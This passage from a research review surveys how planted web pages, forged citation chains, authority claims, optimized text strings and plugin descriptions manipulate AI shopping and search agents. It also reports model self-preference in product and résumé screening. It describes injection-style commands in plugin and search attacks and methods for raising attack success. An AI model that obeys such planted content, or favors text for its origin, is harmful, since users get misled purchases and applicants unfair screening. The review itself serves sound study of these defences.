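| A claim in the snippet but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One forged institutional source | 14.2% | 27.3% | 22.7% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% | 34.1% |
| A forged authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% | 61.4% |

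Most models were more likely to accept the chain of citations than three separate opinions, even though the chain openly leads back to one source. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more vulnerable to the separate opinions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the prominent authority in a chain may prompt a model to check it, while simple agreement offers nothing obvious to check.

A further test on Gemini 3 Flash varied the number of planted pages. The success rate was 39% with one page, 55% with two different pages and 77% with three. Showing the model more copies of the same institutional source barely changed the result, so the model was responding to what looked like separate sources. The loss of competing evidence is unlikely to explain the increase, because copies presumably displaced as many genuine results as different pages did.

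The position of the planted pages made no significant difference, unlike in the page-editing experiments. Those experiments mostly measured which source a model cites first, while this one measured what the model recommends.

Some attacks that failed to win the recommendation still moved the answer toward the attacker's claim. A judging model scored this movement on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was at least 0.3 for 15.0% of failed citation-chain attacks and 2.5% of failed hidden commands. The second figure gives a rough idea of how much movement is random.

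Bi and colleagues held the false claim fixed and varied how well the planted pages supported it. They combined 72,039 real web pages with 770 planted ones about invented brands, and gave ten agents 120 shopping questions. The agents could search and open pages for up to ten rounds. At the first of three levels of support, the planted pages were personal or community posts that asserted the claim without evidence. At the second, they were guides, rankings and reviews that worked the claim into natural text. At the third, they added ratings, certifications, reports and customer feedback.

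When agents saw an invented brand, the ten models recommended it in an average of 43% of runs at the first level (an unsupported assertion), 48% at the second and 51% at the third. The change varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 29.7% to 51.6%, while Kimi K3 hardly changed, at 37.5% and 35.9%. The agents' ability to recognize bad evidence changed much more, falling from 1.02 to 0.33 on a two-point scale scored by another model, as better fabrication made the deception harder to notice.

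The trajectories help explain why. Under the standard prompt, agents obtained independent evidence about the invented brand in only about 2% of the runs in which they had seen it. A run counted only if the agent searched specifically for such evidence and then opened a new page that the researchers had not planted.

These rates are much higher than the 0.0% that Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved against Chen and colleagues' attacks. That doesn't show that one Claude model is safer than the other, because the studies also used different pages and definitions of success. Bi and colleagues count even weak recommendations such as "worth considering", which are easier to obtain in a list of several brands than outright endorsements.

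Related test beds cover other parts of the problem. As Bi and colleagues describe them, Luo and Chen's FORGE replaces real products with fabricated ones, and EcoGEO, by Ye and colleagues, builds coordinated sets of pages. Neither measures whether an agent recovers after it has begun to believe a false claim. (One party posing as many sources also raises a problem for fault models, which usually depend on limiting how many sources can be bad.)

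### True pages that answer a nearby question

A planted page can mislead an agent without containing anything false. Suppose a user wants a camera that works 20 meters underwater, and a seller publishes an accurate page about the best camera for depths of up to 10 meters. The page matches most of the words in the request, so an agent that overlooks the depth will recommend a camera that leaks at 20 meters.

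*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) named this failure and tested it on questions with known answers. In its example, a user asks which film officially won Best Picture, and the agent finds a true statement about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. For each test question, the researchers wrote a closely related question with a different answer, then added documents to the search results that correctly answered the related question. The agent's task was still to answer the original question.

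They ran three models on four sets of 100 questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for web research, had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0% on a benchmark called XBench. It gave the nearby question's answer in 27.0% of those runs. It might have gotten some of those questions wrong anyway, but it gave the nearby answer in 20.7% of runs on questions that it had answered correctly without the added documents.

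The effect wasn't always harmful. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% on another benchmark, BrowseComp+, where it sometimes used the nearby answer as a clue. Ordinary prose misled Tongyi only slightly less often than documents in question-and-answer format did (19% compared with 23%), so the failure does not depend on an artificial format.

Fact-checking the pages would not prevent this, because every statement on them is true. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sellers could exploit the weakness with product pages that closely match a request but fail one of its key conditions. But their experiment used factual questions, and they added the documents to simulated search results. Whether sellers could get such pages retrieved and recommended on the live web remains untested.

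### When planting fails

Planting pages seems to work less well on topics with plenty of good coverage, but there is little direct evidence. In Liu and colleagues' test, the opinion topic had substantial earlier coverage and reached only three of the ten services, but the invented product had no earlier coverage and also reached only three. Guerra and colleagues attached one of their invented claims to a heavily covered news story, the Epstein files, and the claim appeared in only 11.1% of responses. They did not otherwise compare well-covered topics with those that had little or no coverage.

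Having many real pages on a topic probably protects an agent mainly by keeping planted pages out of its search results. Bi and colleagues' agents searched a large collection of real pages about ordinary consumer products, but still often recommended the invented brands once they had seen them.

A model's existing knowledge can also help protect it from planted pages. GPT-5.4 mini recommended the attacker's product in only 0.8% of Chen and colleagues' main cases. It searched 1.36 times per question, which suggests that it relied largely on its existing knowledge. That protection disappeared on a new subject, add-ons for AI agents, where the model accepted an invented product in 17 of 18 cases after seeing three planted sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the invented product in none of the 18 cases, although it often rejected a genuine product in separate tests without an attack. In the main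 experiment, Claude had detected that the planted pages looked coordinated and answered from the remaining sources.

Opening pages stops one narrow kind of attack, in which the false claim appears only in the snippet and the page itself is neutral. That attack succeeded in 1.2% of cases. But if the claim is also on the page, opening it gives the agent more of the attacker's text to read. In traces from 100 XBench questions, Tongyi opened at least one of Zhang and colleagues' added documents in 74 runs and Gemini 3 Flash in two. Tongyi's accuracy on that benchmark fell by 17.3 points and Gemini's by 3.3. With only two models, other differences between them could explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that reading whole pages by itself protects agents.

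Letting agents search again appears to be more useful. Bi and colleagues compared agents that could keep searching with agents that received the full text of the top results from a single search and then had to answer. Continued searching reduced recommendations of invented brands for both models tested, under both prompts. Turning on step-by-step reasoning also helped. Among runs under the standard prompt in which a model saw an invented brand, reasoning lowered the share that recommended one from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B.

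## Authority claims and sales language in product listings and tool descriptions

An agent that has found several suitable products must choose one, and the listings may differ little except in their wording. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested which wording decides that choice. They used skincare because buyers cannot judge a cream before they buy it, and rival creams contain nearly the same ingredients. They asked three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, to recommend a product from a list in the prompt to a 25-year-old programmer with oily, acne-prone skin.

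### A familiar name breaks ties

In the first experiment, the list contained ten products with the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. One came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. A model with no preference would pick the real brand about 10% of the time, but the real brand was chosen in all 670 valid trials.

That preference usually disappeared once the invented brand had a better rating, a lower price or more reviews. In a choice between two products, the invented brand won 6.0% of trials when the ratings were equal and 64.3% when it had the smallest rating advantage in the experiment. Chu and Hou draw a straight line between those two results and estimate that the brand would win half the trials with an advantage of 0.075 stars. By the same method, they estimate that it would also win half with a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as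 many reviews.

The figure of 0.075 is less exact than it looks, because the smallest advantage in the experiment works out at about 0.1 stars. It is also an average across models that differed widely. At that smallest advantage, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o mini, 83% with Gemini and only 22% with Claude. Larger advantages raised Claude's rate to no more than about 42.5%, so it stayed below half at every advantage tested.

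The brand name mattered most when the specifications gave no clear answer. Chu and Hou had the models rank ten products and varied the quality of the specifications for real and invented brands. Both came first with excellent specifications and near the bottom with poor ones. With medium specifications, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 and the invented brand 5.6. In smaller tests with USB cables and AA batteries, the real brand also won every tie, but its advantage shrank considerably when a rival was slightly better.

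These trials always set a real brand name against invented ones, so they reveal little about competition between two real brands. Models may not favor the brands that shoppers know well. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to name up to five brands in each of five categories. The models had no product list or web search. In 240 answers per category, they never named L.L.Bean for hiking jackets, Craftsman for cordless drills or Philips for coffee makers. In most categories, a brand's prominence in the answers had little to do with how readily shoppers think of it.

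Chu and Hou, by contrast, picked brands that all three models put in their top five every time they were asked in English. Their result is best read as showing only that a brand a model already recommends beats a name it has never seen. Neither study tested whether L.L.Bean would lose to Patagonia in a list of identical jackets.

### Evidence works better than urgency

If a small difference in quality can beat a familiar name, a sentence that merely looks like evidence of quality might do the same. Chu and Hou tested this by keeping the specifications of two products identical, giving the real brand a neutral description and adding sales copy to the invented brand's listing. Without the copy, the invented brand won about 4% of the time. The table gives its win rate with each kind of copy:

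| Type of copy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: dermatologists and a clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Social proof: popularity and satisfied users | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Anchoring: comparison with dearer products | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Scarcity: small batches that sell out | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Loss aversion: damage from going without | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

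The authority copy cited a peer-reviewed trial of 120 participants that Chu and Hou had made up. They estimated that its effect was equivalent to about 0.17 rating stars. The social-proof copy said that 92% of users had improved within four weeks. Both claims, if true, would be evidence that the product worked, whereas the scarcity copy said only that it might soon be out of stock.

The prompt had also told the models to choose based on the description, price, rating and review count, and only the descriptions differed. A model that chose the cream whose description cited a clinical trial was therefore doing what the user asked. Its mistake was to treat the trial as real, but nothing in the prompt showed that it was made up.

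The difference between authority and sales pressure is large enough to trust. The 95% confidence interval for authority runs from 58.9% to 86.7%, above the upper limit of 21.1% for anchoring. The results for single models are less certain. Claude chose a product with an invented trial more often (55%) than one with a better rating (at most about 42.5%), but the interval for the invented trial runs from 24.4% to 85.0%, so the true order could be reversed.

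Chu and Hou then varied the strength of the authority claims. The subtle version mentioned only that dermatologists had contributed to the formula, and it won between 11.7% and 15.0% of trials, depending on the model. The moderate version is the one in the table. The aggressive version named a university laboratory and a journal, and claimed an award and a 97% recommendation rate among dermatologists. Moving from the moderate to the aggressive version raised the win rate from 68.8% to 92.5% with GPT-4o mini and from 99.3% to 100% with Gemini, but lowered it from 55.0% to 8.8% with Claude.

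When Chu and Hou combined authority with social proof, Claude's rate also fell, to 21.2%, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 91.2%. They suggest that Claude may treat the combination as too good to be true. That is plausible, but the aggressive copy changed the kind of claim as well as its strength. It left out the trial's sample size and statistical result, and it named institutions the model might know something about. Any of these changes could explain the drop, and Chu and Hou call the pattern exploratory because they tested only three levels.

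According to Chu and Hou, *Bias Beware* (Filandrianos et al., 2025) showed that authority and social-proof language can also shift recommendations outside skincare, for coffee machines, cameras and books.

Authority copy does much less to help a product get found. In a small test with a retrieval step, it barely changed how closely a listing matched the query. When the search step passed on all ten products, the one with authority copy won 81% of trials. When it passed on only five and no listing had authority copy, the real brand never reached the model, because its description matched the query worse than most of the others. A familiar name cannot win a comparison that it never enters. (This was a very simple search system with no reranking step, so commercial engines may behave differently.)

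### One line on a shopping page

The models in the skincare test received tidy lists in a single prompt. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested shorter cues on agents that had to use a website. Its software, ABxLab, sits between the agent and the site and alters each page before the agent reads it. Each agent had two similar products from a test shop open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in the cart.

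The software added one line below the title of one product or left both pages unchanged. It used ten different lines:

- **Authority:** a recommendation by leading experts, or the top pick of the review site Wirecutter
- **Popularity:** a best seller, or more than 50,000 purchases
- **Scarcity:** a limited edition, or an offer that ends within the hour
- **Drawbacks:** a newer version exists, or the buyer cannot return the product
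- **Incentives:** free shipping, or a second item free

Cherep and colleagues ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models and asked 30 people to make 50 choices each from the same product pairs. The table shows how many percentage points the cues added, on average, to the chance that an agent or person chose the favored product. For the two drawbacks, that was the other product in the pair. Ratings and prices were equal in the matched pairs, while in the ordinary pairs ratings could differ by up to ten points on a 100-point scale and prices by up to 50%.

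| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23.9 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.7 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| **People** | **9.9** | **Not tested** |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8.8 | 25.2 |
| o4 Mini | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 8.7 |
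| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | −5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −4.0 | 11.8 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but for these cues that holds for only eight of the 17 models. The most striking figures, such as GPT-4o's 62.1 points, come from matched pairs, which the human participants never saw. The human figure is also uncertain because it comes from 30 people. The experiment does establish that some widely used models from 2025 and earlier responded about three times as strongly to a single added line as this group of people did.

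A low figure in the table isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment. GPT-4.1 Nano probably ignored the cues because it nearly always bought the product it had viewed first. Being viewed first raised a product's chances by 88.8 points. By contrast, o3 mostly followed the ratings in ordinary pairs, where a higher rating raised a product's chances by 77.6 points. When ratings and prices were equal, the cues had six times as much effect on o3 as in ordinary pairs. GPT-5 behaved similarly. For these two models, as in the skincare trials, the wording mattered most when the better-known signs of quality could not settle the choice.

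The Wirecutter line had the largest effect, followed by the free second item and the best-seller claim. Unlike the other two, the free item has real value, so an agent that accepts the offer may be serving the user well. But agents also responded to it for goods that few people need two of. In ordinary pairs, the offer added 37.2 points for durable goods such as cameras and mirrors, compared with 41.9 for consumables such as cookies. The averages in the table therefore combine responses to good reasons, weak reasons and empty phrases.

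The request asked for the "best" product without saying what the user cared about. When Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of the cues almost disappeared. The agents almost always followed the cues when told that the user valued such recommendations highly. Some of what looks like gullibility may therefore be an agent's attempt to fill a gap in its instructions.

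A model's score on one shopping test is a poor guide to its behavior on another. GPT-4o mini, which appears in both studies, chose the skincare product with an invented trial 69% of the time, against a baseline of about 4% across the three models. But in ABxLab it hardly responded to the short cues and tended to buy the product it had viewed second, by 50.5 points in matched pairs.

### Descriptions that sell a tool

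Agents choose between tools as well as products. A plugin is an outside service that a model can call, for example to fetch the news. The plugin's provider writes the description that the model reads when choosing a service, and users rarely see it.

Nestaas and colleagues tested news plugins on Claude 3 and GPT-4 models in 2024. The models chose a plugin described as the best source of news on the internet about as often as one with a plain description. A far more extreme description made models select the plugin up to 7.2 times as often as a comparable rival, and in some cases raised its selection rate from 0% to over 90%.

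The paper attributes this success to highly exaggerated claims and says that the description needed no explicit instruction. But the one extreme description printed in its appendix accuses rival providers of human trafficking and money laundering, and then instructs the model to use only the attacker's plugin. Other descriptions may have worked without such an instruction, but the effect of the accusations cannot be separated from that of the instruction in the printed example.

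The search experiments in the same paper have the same limitation, because every search attack printed in the appendix contains an explicit command. This is true of the attacks that promote a camera, those that promote or suppress a news source, and those that steer questions about the researchers' laboratory to a particular page. Nestaas and colleagues report that greeting Bing by name and praising the product was sometimes enough, but their printed example also includes a statement that Bing should recommend no other camera. The skincare trials are better evidence that claims can work alone, because their sales copy contained no instructions to the models.

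*Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes another early experiment, which used an optimized string instead of readable claims. The user asked Llama-2 for an affordable coffee machine, and the model chose from ten invented products. Kumar and Lakkaraju added a "strategic text sequence" to the listing for a $199 machine that the model almost never recommended. An algorithm adjusted the sequence to make the model more likely to begin its answer with that machine. After 100 rounds of changes, the machine became the top recommendation.

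At first, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 tests when the researchers shuffled the products. They made it more reliable by also shuffling the list during optimization. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which Llama-2 allows, although Kumar and Lakkaraju note that earlier work had transferred similar strings to closed models. Their string could promote a product that clearly didn't meet the user's request, while the skincare copy mostly made a difference when the products were otherwise equal.

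### Relevance and credibility

The success of invented trials seems to conflict with Wan and colleagues' finding that models often put relevance to the question ahead of signs of credibility. If that finding applied to shopping, a seller would gain more by repeating the buyer's words than by citing dermatologists.

Differences in relevance explain much of the conflict. The texts that Wan and colleagues used could differ greatly in how directly they answered the question, whereas the skincare listings all described the same kind of product with the same specifications. Because the listings were equally relevant, a sign of credibility could decide the choice.

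The most successful claims were also relevant to the request. A trial in which a cream worked bears more directly on a request for a good cream than a claim that the batch is limited. The ABxLab agents had to find the best product, and a line calling one product a top pick nearly repeated the wording of that task. Nestaas and colleagues observed a similar effect on Bing, which mentioned only the attacker's camera in 36% of answers when the attacker's text echoed a request for the best camera, and in 0% to 9% otherwise. But that text also contained a command, so the echo may have made the command more effective rather than the claim more convincing.

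The wording of a user's request can have a similar effect, even without a product listing. In a study by Malthouse and colleagues, models never named Craftsman when asked simply for a drill. They named it in 35.4% of answers when the request described a buyer's needs and budget, and in 81.3% when the request borrowed language from Craftsman's own marketing. For L.L.Bean jackets, the rates for the last two kinds of request were 5.4% and 88.5%. The models evidently had information about both brands but often left them out unless the request used the right words.

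Relevance does not explain every result, though. The aggressive skincare copy consisted mostly of appeals to prestige, yet GPT-4o mini and Gemini chose the product more than 90% of the time. Signs of credibility clearly influenced those two models. None of these studies compared a listing that makes a relevant claim without a source to one that cites a prestigious source without a relevant claim, a comparison that could separate the effect of relevance from that of credibility.

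### When a plain tone works better

An authority claim is also different from an authoritative tone. The skincare copy added supposed evidence, while the GEO edits that made a page sound more authoritative mostly changed its style, with weak and unstable results. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared styles more directly in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* They gave five agents claims to fact-check and planted misleading passages among the search results. Some passages were formal, with citations and statistics, some used the neutral tone of a news agency, and some read like informal, hedged rumors.

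Without planted passages, 7.9% of the agents' verdicts were wrong. Rumors raised the error rate to 36.9%, formal passages to 42.4% and newswire passages to 54.8%. These rates exclude cases in which an agent declined to give a verdict. Newswire was the most misleading style for each of the five agents. Zhan and colleagues think training has taught models to distrust openly persuasive writing but to accept neutral-sounding facts, although they did not test that explanation.

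This fits Bagga and colleagues' result with GPT-5, where rewrites full of superlatives did worse and careful, neutral ones did slightly better. It also fits part of the skincare evidence. The moderate authority copy, which was short and factual, worked on all three models. The more boastful version failed with Claude but did even better than the moderate copy with GPT-4o mini, so a plain tone is not the most effective for every model.

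The style results may not apply to current shopping agents, because the agents tested were judging factual claims rather than choosing products, and the models dated from 2024. Zhan and colleagues repeated some of their other tests on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With half the search results poisoned, the newer models had an average error rate of 42.5%, compared with 58.4% for the older group. The comparison of styles was not repeated, so newswire prose may no longer be the most persuasive style for newer models.

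They also tested whether cautious wording makes a claim less believable. Each claim appeared in two versions, one with a phrase such as "results suggest" and one with "results prove". Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims in the cautious version and 6.8% in the confident version. For false claims, the error rates were similar, at 43.1% and 45.7%. If this carried over to shopping, a seller who described a real trial with proper caution could lose to one who invented a trial and presented its result as certain.

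That evidence is thin, however. The percentages imply only about 15 claims per model in each condition, so the 20-point differences for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 amount to about three claims each. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no difference on true claims, and Qwen2.5 showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

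## Models' preference for machine-written text

If models prefer text that a model wrote, a seller can have one rewrite a listing without changing its facts, and a job applicant can do the same with a résumé. This may be easier than citing an invented trial, which requires lying, or adding a best-seller label, which makes a new claim. The rewritten text gives no command, hides nothing and may be entirely true, so it counts as honest GEO by the three properties used to sort the cases. But it could still shift an agent's choice for a reason unrelated to what the user wants.

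### Two descriptions of the same product

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, took 109 products from an online shop and had GPT-4 reduce each seller's description to a list of features. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote new descriptions from the lists without seeing the originals. Eight models chose between the human and machine versions, and had to pick one even if the products were more or less identical. In a second test, the two writing models read 100 scientific papers with the abstracts removed and wrote new abstracts. The choosing models then compared the human and machine abstracts and picked one paper for a literature review.

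The table shows how often each model chose the version that GPT-4 wrote. For products, GPT-4 worked from two prompts, one for an attractive advertisement and one for a plain listing.

| Model choosing | Product advertisement | Plain product listing | Paper abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 90% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95% | 96% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 79% | 82% |
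| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83% | 86% | 79% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 84% | 82% | 71% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 53% | 56% | 52% |

Plain listings did about as well as advertisements, so the instruction to sell was not the main cause of the models' preference. Only the smallest model chose almost at random.

*AI–AI bias* (2025), the journal version, added 250 film summaries and had five models write as well as choose. It also compared the models with people, who did not know which text came from a machine:

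| Text | Writer | Models chose machine text | People chose machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

For products, the models and the people preferred different texts. For abstracts and films, they usually had the same preference, and it was mostly stronger in the models. The film texts are the least closely matched, because the models that wrote the summaries received only a title and a year. Their summaries may have contained different facts from the human ones.

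The human figures come from 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text, whom Laurito and colleagues hired through an online job board. They call this comparison preliminary. The human and model rates are also not directly comparable, because the preprint's counts include "no preference" answers in the human totals but exclude invalid answers from the models' totals. Without the "no preference" answers, the human rate for GPT-3.5's abstracts rises from 46% to 53%, close to the rates of several models. The human rate for GPT-4's product descriptions rises only from 28% to 30%, so the gap between humans and models remains for products.

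Each model saw every pair in both orders, because models often choose by position. Llama 3.1 70B took the first product 73% of the time. Swapping the order stops this position bias from creating a false preference, but the bias can still hide a real one. In an example from the study, a model takes the first text 80% of the time, regardless of who wrote it, and picks machine text in 90% of the remaining cases. Overall, it would pick machine text only 58% of the time.

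The experiment measures how models choose between otherwise equal products. It didn't vary price or rating, so it's unknown how much worse a product could be and still be chosen for its machine-written text.

### A shared taste

The preprint's subtitle was "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content". This is a stronger claim than saying they favor text written by any model. If each model favored its own writing, a seller would have to know which model the buyer's agent runs on, but a single rewrite would work for all of them if models favor machine-written text in general.

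Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the journal version's public data to separate the two. Five models had judged text from the same five models, and he split each result into parts:

share choosing machine text = overall average + appeal of the writer's text + chooser's general taste for machine text + own-text premium + noise

The premium is how much more often a model chooses its own text over the human version than it chooses another model's text over the human version. For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. The premium was −1.0 points for abstracts and 5.4 for films. The pooled estimate was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data would almost certainly have shown a premium of five points but could easily have missed one of two points.

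Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recompute it from the public counts. The answer also fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that Gemini, GPT and Claude engines shared most of their rules for choosing pages.

### Self-preference in résumé screening

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied hiring, where models increasingly write résumés for applicants and screen them for employers. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, removed the opening summary from each, and had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. The same model then chose between the two summaries.

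Xu and colleagues report the gap between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the applicant's. GPT-4o had a gap of 98 percentage points, choosing its own summary in about 99% of pairs and the applicant's in about 1%. After a statistical adjustment for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the gap was 82 points, equivalent to GPT-4o choosing its own summary in about 91% of pairs. The adjusted gaps were 79 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 72 for DeepSeek-V3.

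Many of these comparisons were uneven. A quarter of the applicants' summaries had 32 words or fewer, and the shortest had three, while the models were told to write 32 to 84 words. A model could also include achievements that the applicant had left out. In a better test of rewording, Xu and colleagues had the models polish the existing summary while preserving its content. Most of Llama's preference remained, with its adjusted gap falling from 79 points to 69.

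These comparisons set a model's own text against a person's, so they can't distinguish a preference for the model's own text from a preference for machine text in general. The study's comparisons between models suggest a general preference. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's in about 64% of pairs, but GPT-4o also chose DeepSeek-V3's over its own in about 70%. When the models polished existing summaries, GPT-4o preferred both other models' versions to its own in roughly three-quarters of pairs. These results don't fit the abstract's claim that models consistently prefer their own résumés to those of other models.

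Eighteen people also judged samples of 30 pairs each. The three models checked against these judgments kept choosing their own summary over the applicant's even when the people thought the applicant's was better. In comparisons between models, the models showed no statistically significant self-preference when the people's judgments were used as the standard of quality. However, the interval for one comparison ran from −22 to 47 points, so this check could have missed a sizable effect.

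Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on hiring by simulating shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool held two versions of each of five candidates, one with a summary written by a person and one with a summary written by the screening model, competing for four interviews. By the study's measure, the versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting. The gap would probably be smaller on a real shortlist, because real applicants differ in their qualifications.

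### Machine text in search results

Machine-written pages may also have an advantage before an agent reads anything. Dai and colleagues coined the term "source bias" for the tendency of retrievers, the models that match pages to a query, to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Retrievers of this kind score text but don't write it, so source bias cannot be a form of self-preference.

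Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the preference for machine-written text with four retrievers on two collections in which Llama 2 had rewritten every passage. On scientific claims, the retriever TAS-B scored 31.7 out of 100 for ranking Llama 2's version of the right passage first and 20.0 for ranking the human version first.

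All four retrievers had trained on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries matched with relevant passages. Retrievers without that training had no consistent preference. One of them, Contriever, favored human text on the scientific claims by 27.7 to 22.7, but after training on MS MARCO it favored machine text by 31.0 to 24.0.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on labeled search results favored machine text in all 70 retriever-dataset combinations, although nine of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results. Training three of those on MS MARCO moved them toward machine text in 34 of 42 combinations. In the remaining eight combinations, the training weakened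 an existing preference for machine text.

Keyword-based search has less predictable preferences, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). A seller also can't count on a rewrite to make a page easier to find. In the SAGEO Arena test by Kim and colleagues, rewriting the body text reduced a page's presence in the search results.

### Familiar wording, tidy style or better writing

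One explanation is that machine text is made of familiar word patterns. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity measures how surprising the whole text is:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability per token)

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text's tokens are under a language model. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Machine text usually has lower perplexity than human text, because models tend to generate likely words. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that retrievers wrongly score text as more relevant because its perplexity is low.

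The direct evidence for this is weak. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retriever's own encoder and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as chance would predict. Huang and colleagues found correlations of −0.021 to −0.033 between perplexity and retrieval scores across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents. But a correlation across documents on many subjects could miss a larger effect between two versions of the same passage.

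Their broader explanation is more convincing. In MS MARCO, passages labeled relevant tend to have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest, and machine text differs from human text in the same ways. A retriever can therefore learn to use these features as a shortcut for judging relevance. Balancing the features in the training data reduced the bias. Length does not explain why the bias favors machine text, because the retrievers trained on labeled results still favored machine passages after the researchers lengthened those passages.

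Żatuchin cites a study by Wataoka and colleagues in which models choosing between texts scored low-perplexity text higher, regardless of who wrote it. This could lead different models to prefer the same texts. Xu and colleagues instead suspect that models recognize their own writing, an ability that Panickssery and colleagues had linked to self-preference. However, two later studies in Żatuchin's review found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

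Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the résumé cut its gap from 82 points to 61, and combining its vote with those of two small models cut the gap to 30. We can't learn much from the vote about what causes the preference, because the small models had almost no preference and would dilute GPT-4o's whatever its cause.

Style accounts for part of the effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues, also in Żatuchin's review, rewrote competing answers in the same style, which reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. This result does not show how much of the effect comes from tidy structure and how much from familiar wording. Laurito and colleagues left an analysis of style to future work.

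Models may prefer machine-written text partly because it is better written. The research assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence from Wiles and colleagues that help from an algorithm improves résumé writing and increases hiring. A clear abstract may also be a sign of a clear paper. It is harder to justify judging a product such as a camera by how well its description is written, since the writing doesn't affect the product's quality.

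### Telling bias from quality

A fair test would give the human and the model the same facts, length and layout, and show each pair of texts in both orders. It would also include text from other models, to isolate self-preference, and a version edited by a skilled human, because an apparent preference for machine text could be a preference for edited text. Neither the shopping study nor the hiring study included a human-edited version.

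Studies also need a measure of quality that does not depend on the model under test. Statistical controls for tone and grammar are a poor substitute because they can miss real differences in quality, and if the bias is a response to style, adjusting for style removes part of the bias.

Researchers generally find less self-preference when they use stricter tests. According to Żatuchin's review, Roytburg and colleagues found that only about half of previously reported cases held up under a better statistical baseline. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of texts of equal quality, and eight favored their own text while nine favored the other text. On tasks with checkable answers, another team found that strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. These results concern self-preference and leave open whether models prefer machine-written text in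 general.

The shopping and hiring experiments used no model released after 2024, and the work discussed here includes no direct replication on newer ones. The closest is Bagga and colleagues' shopping test, in which most of the optimized rewriting prompts failed to raise a product's position when GPT-5 did the ranking. This result is a reason to doubt that machine rewriting alone is enough to sway a current model, but it does not disprove the earlier finding, because the original listings may already have been polished sales copy.

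### People who write for themselves

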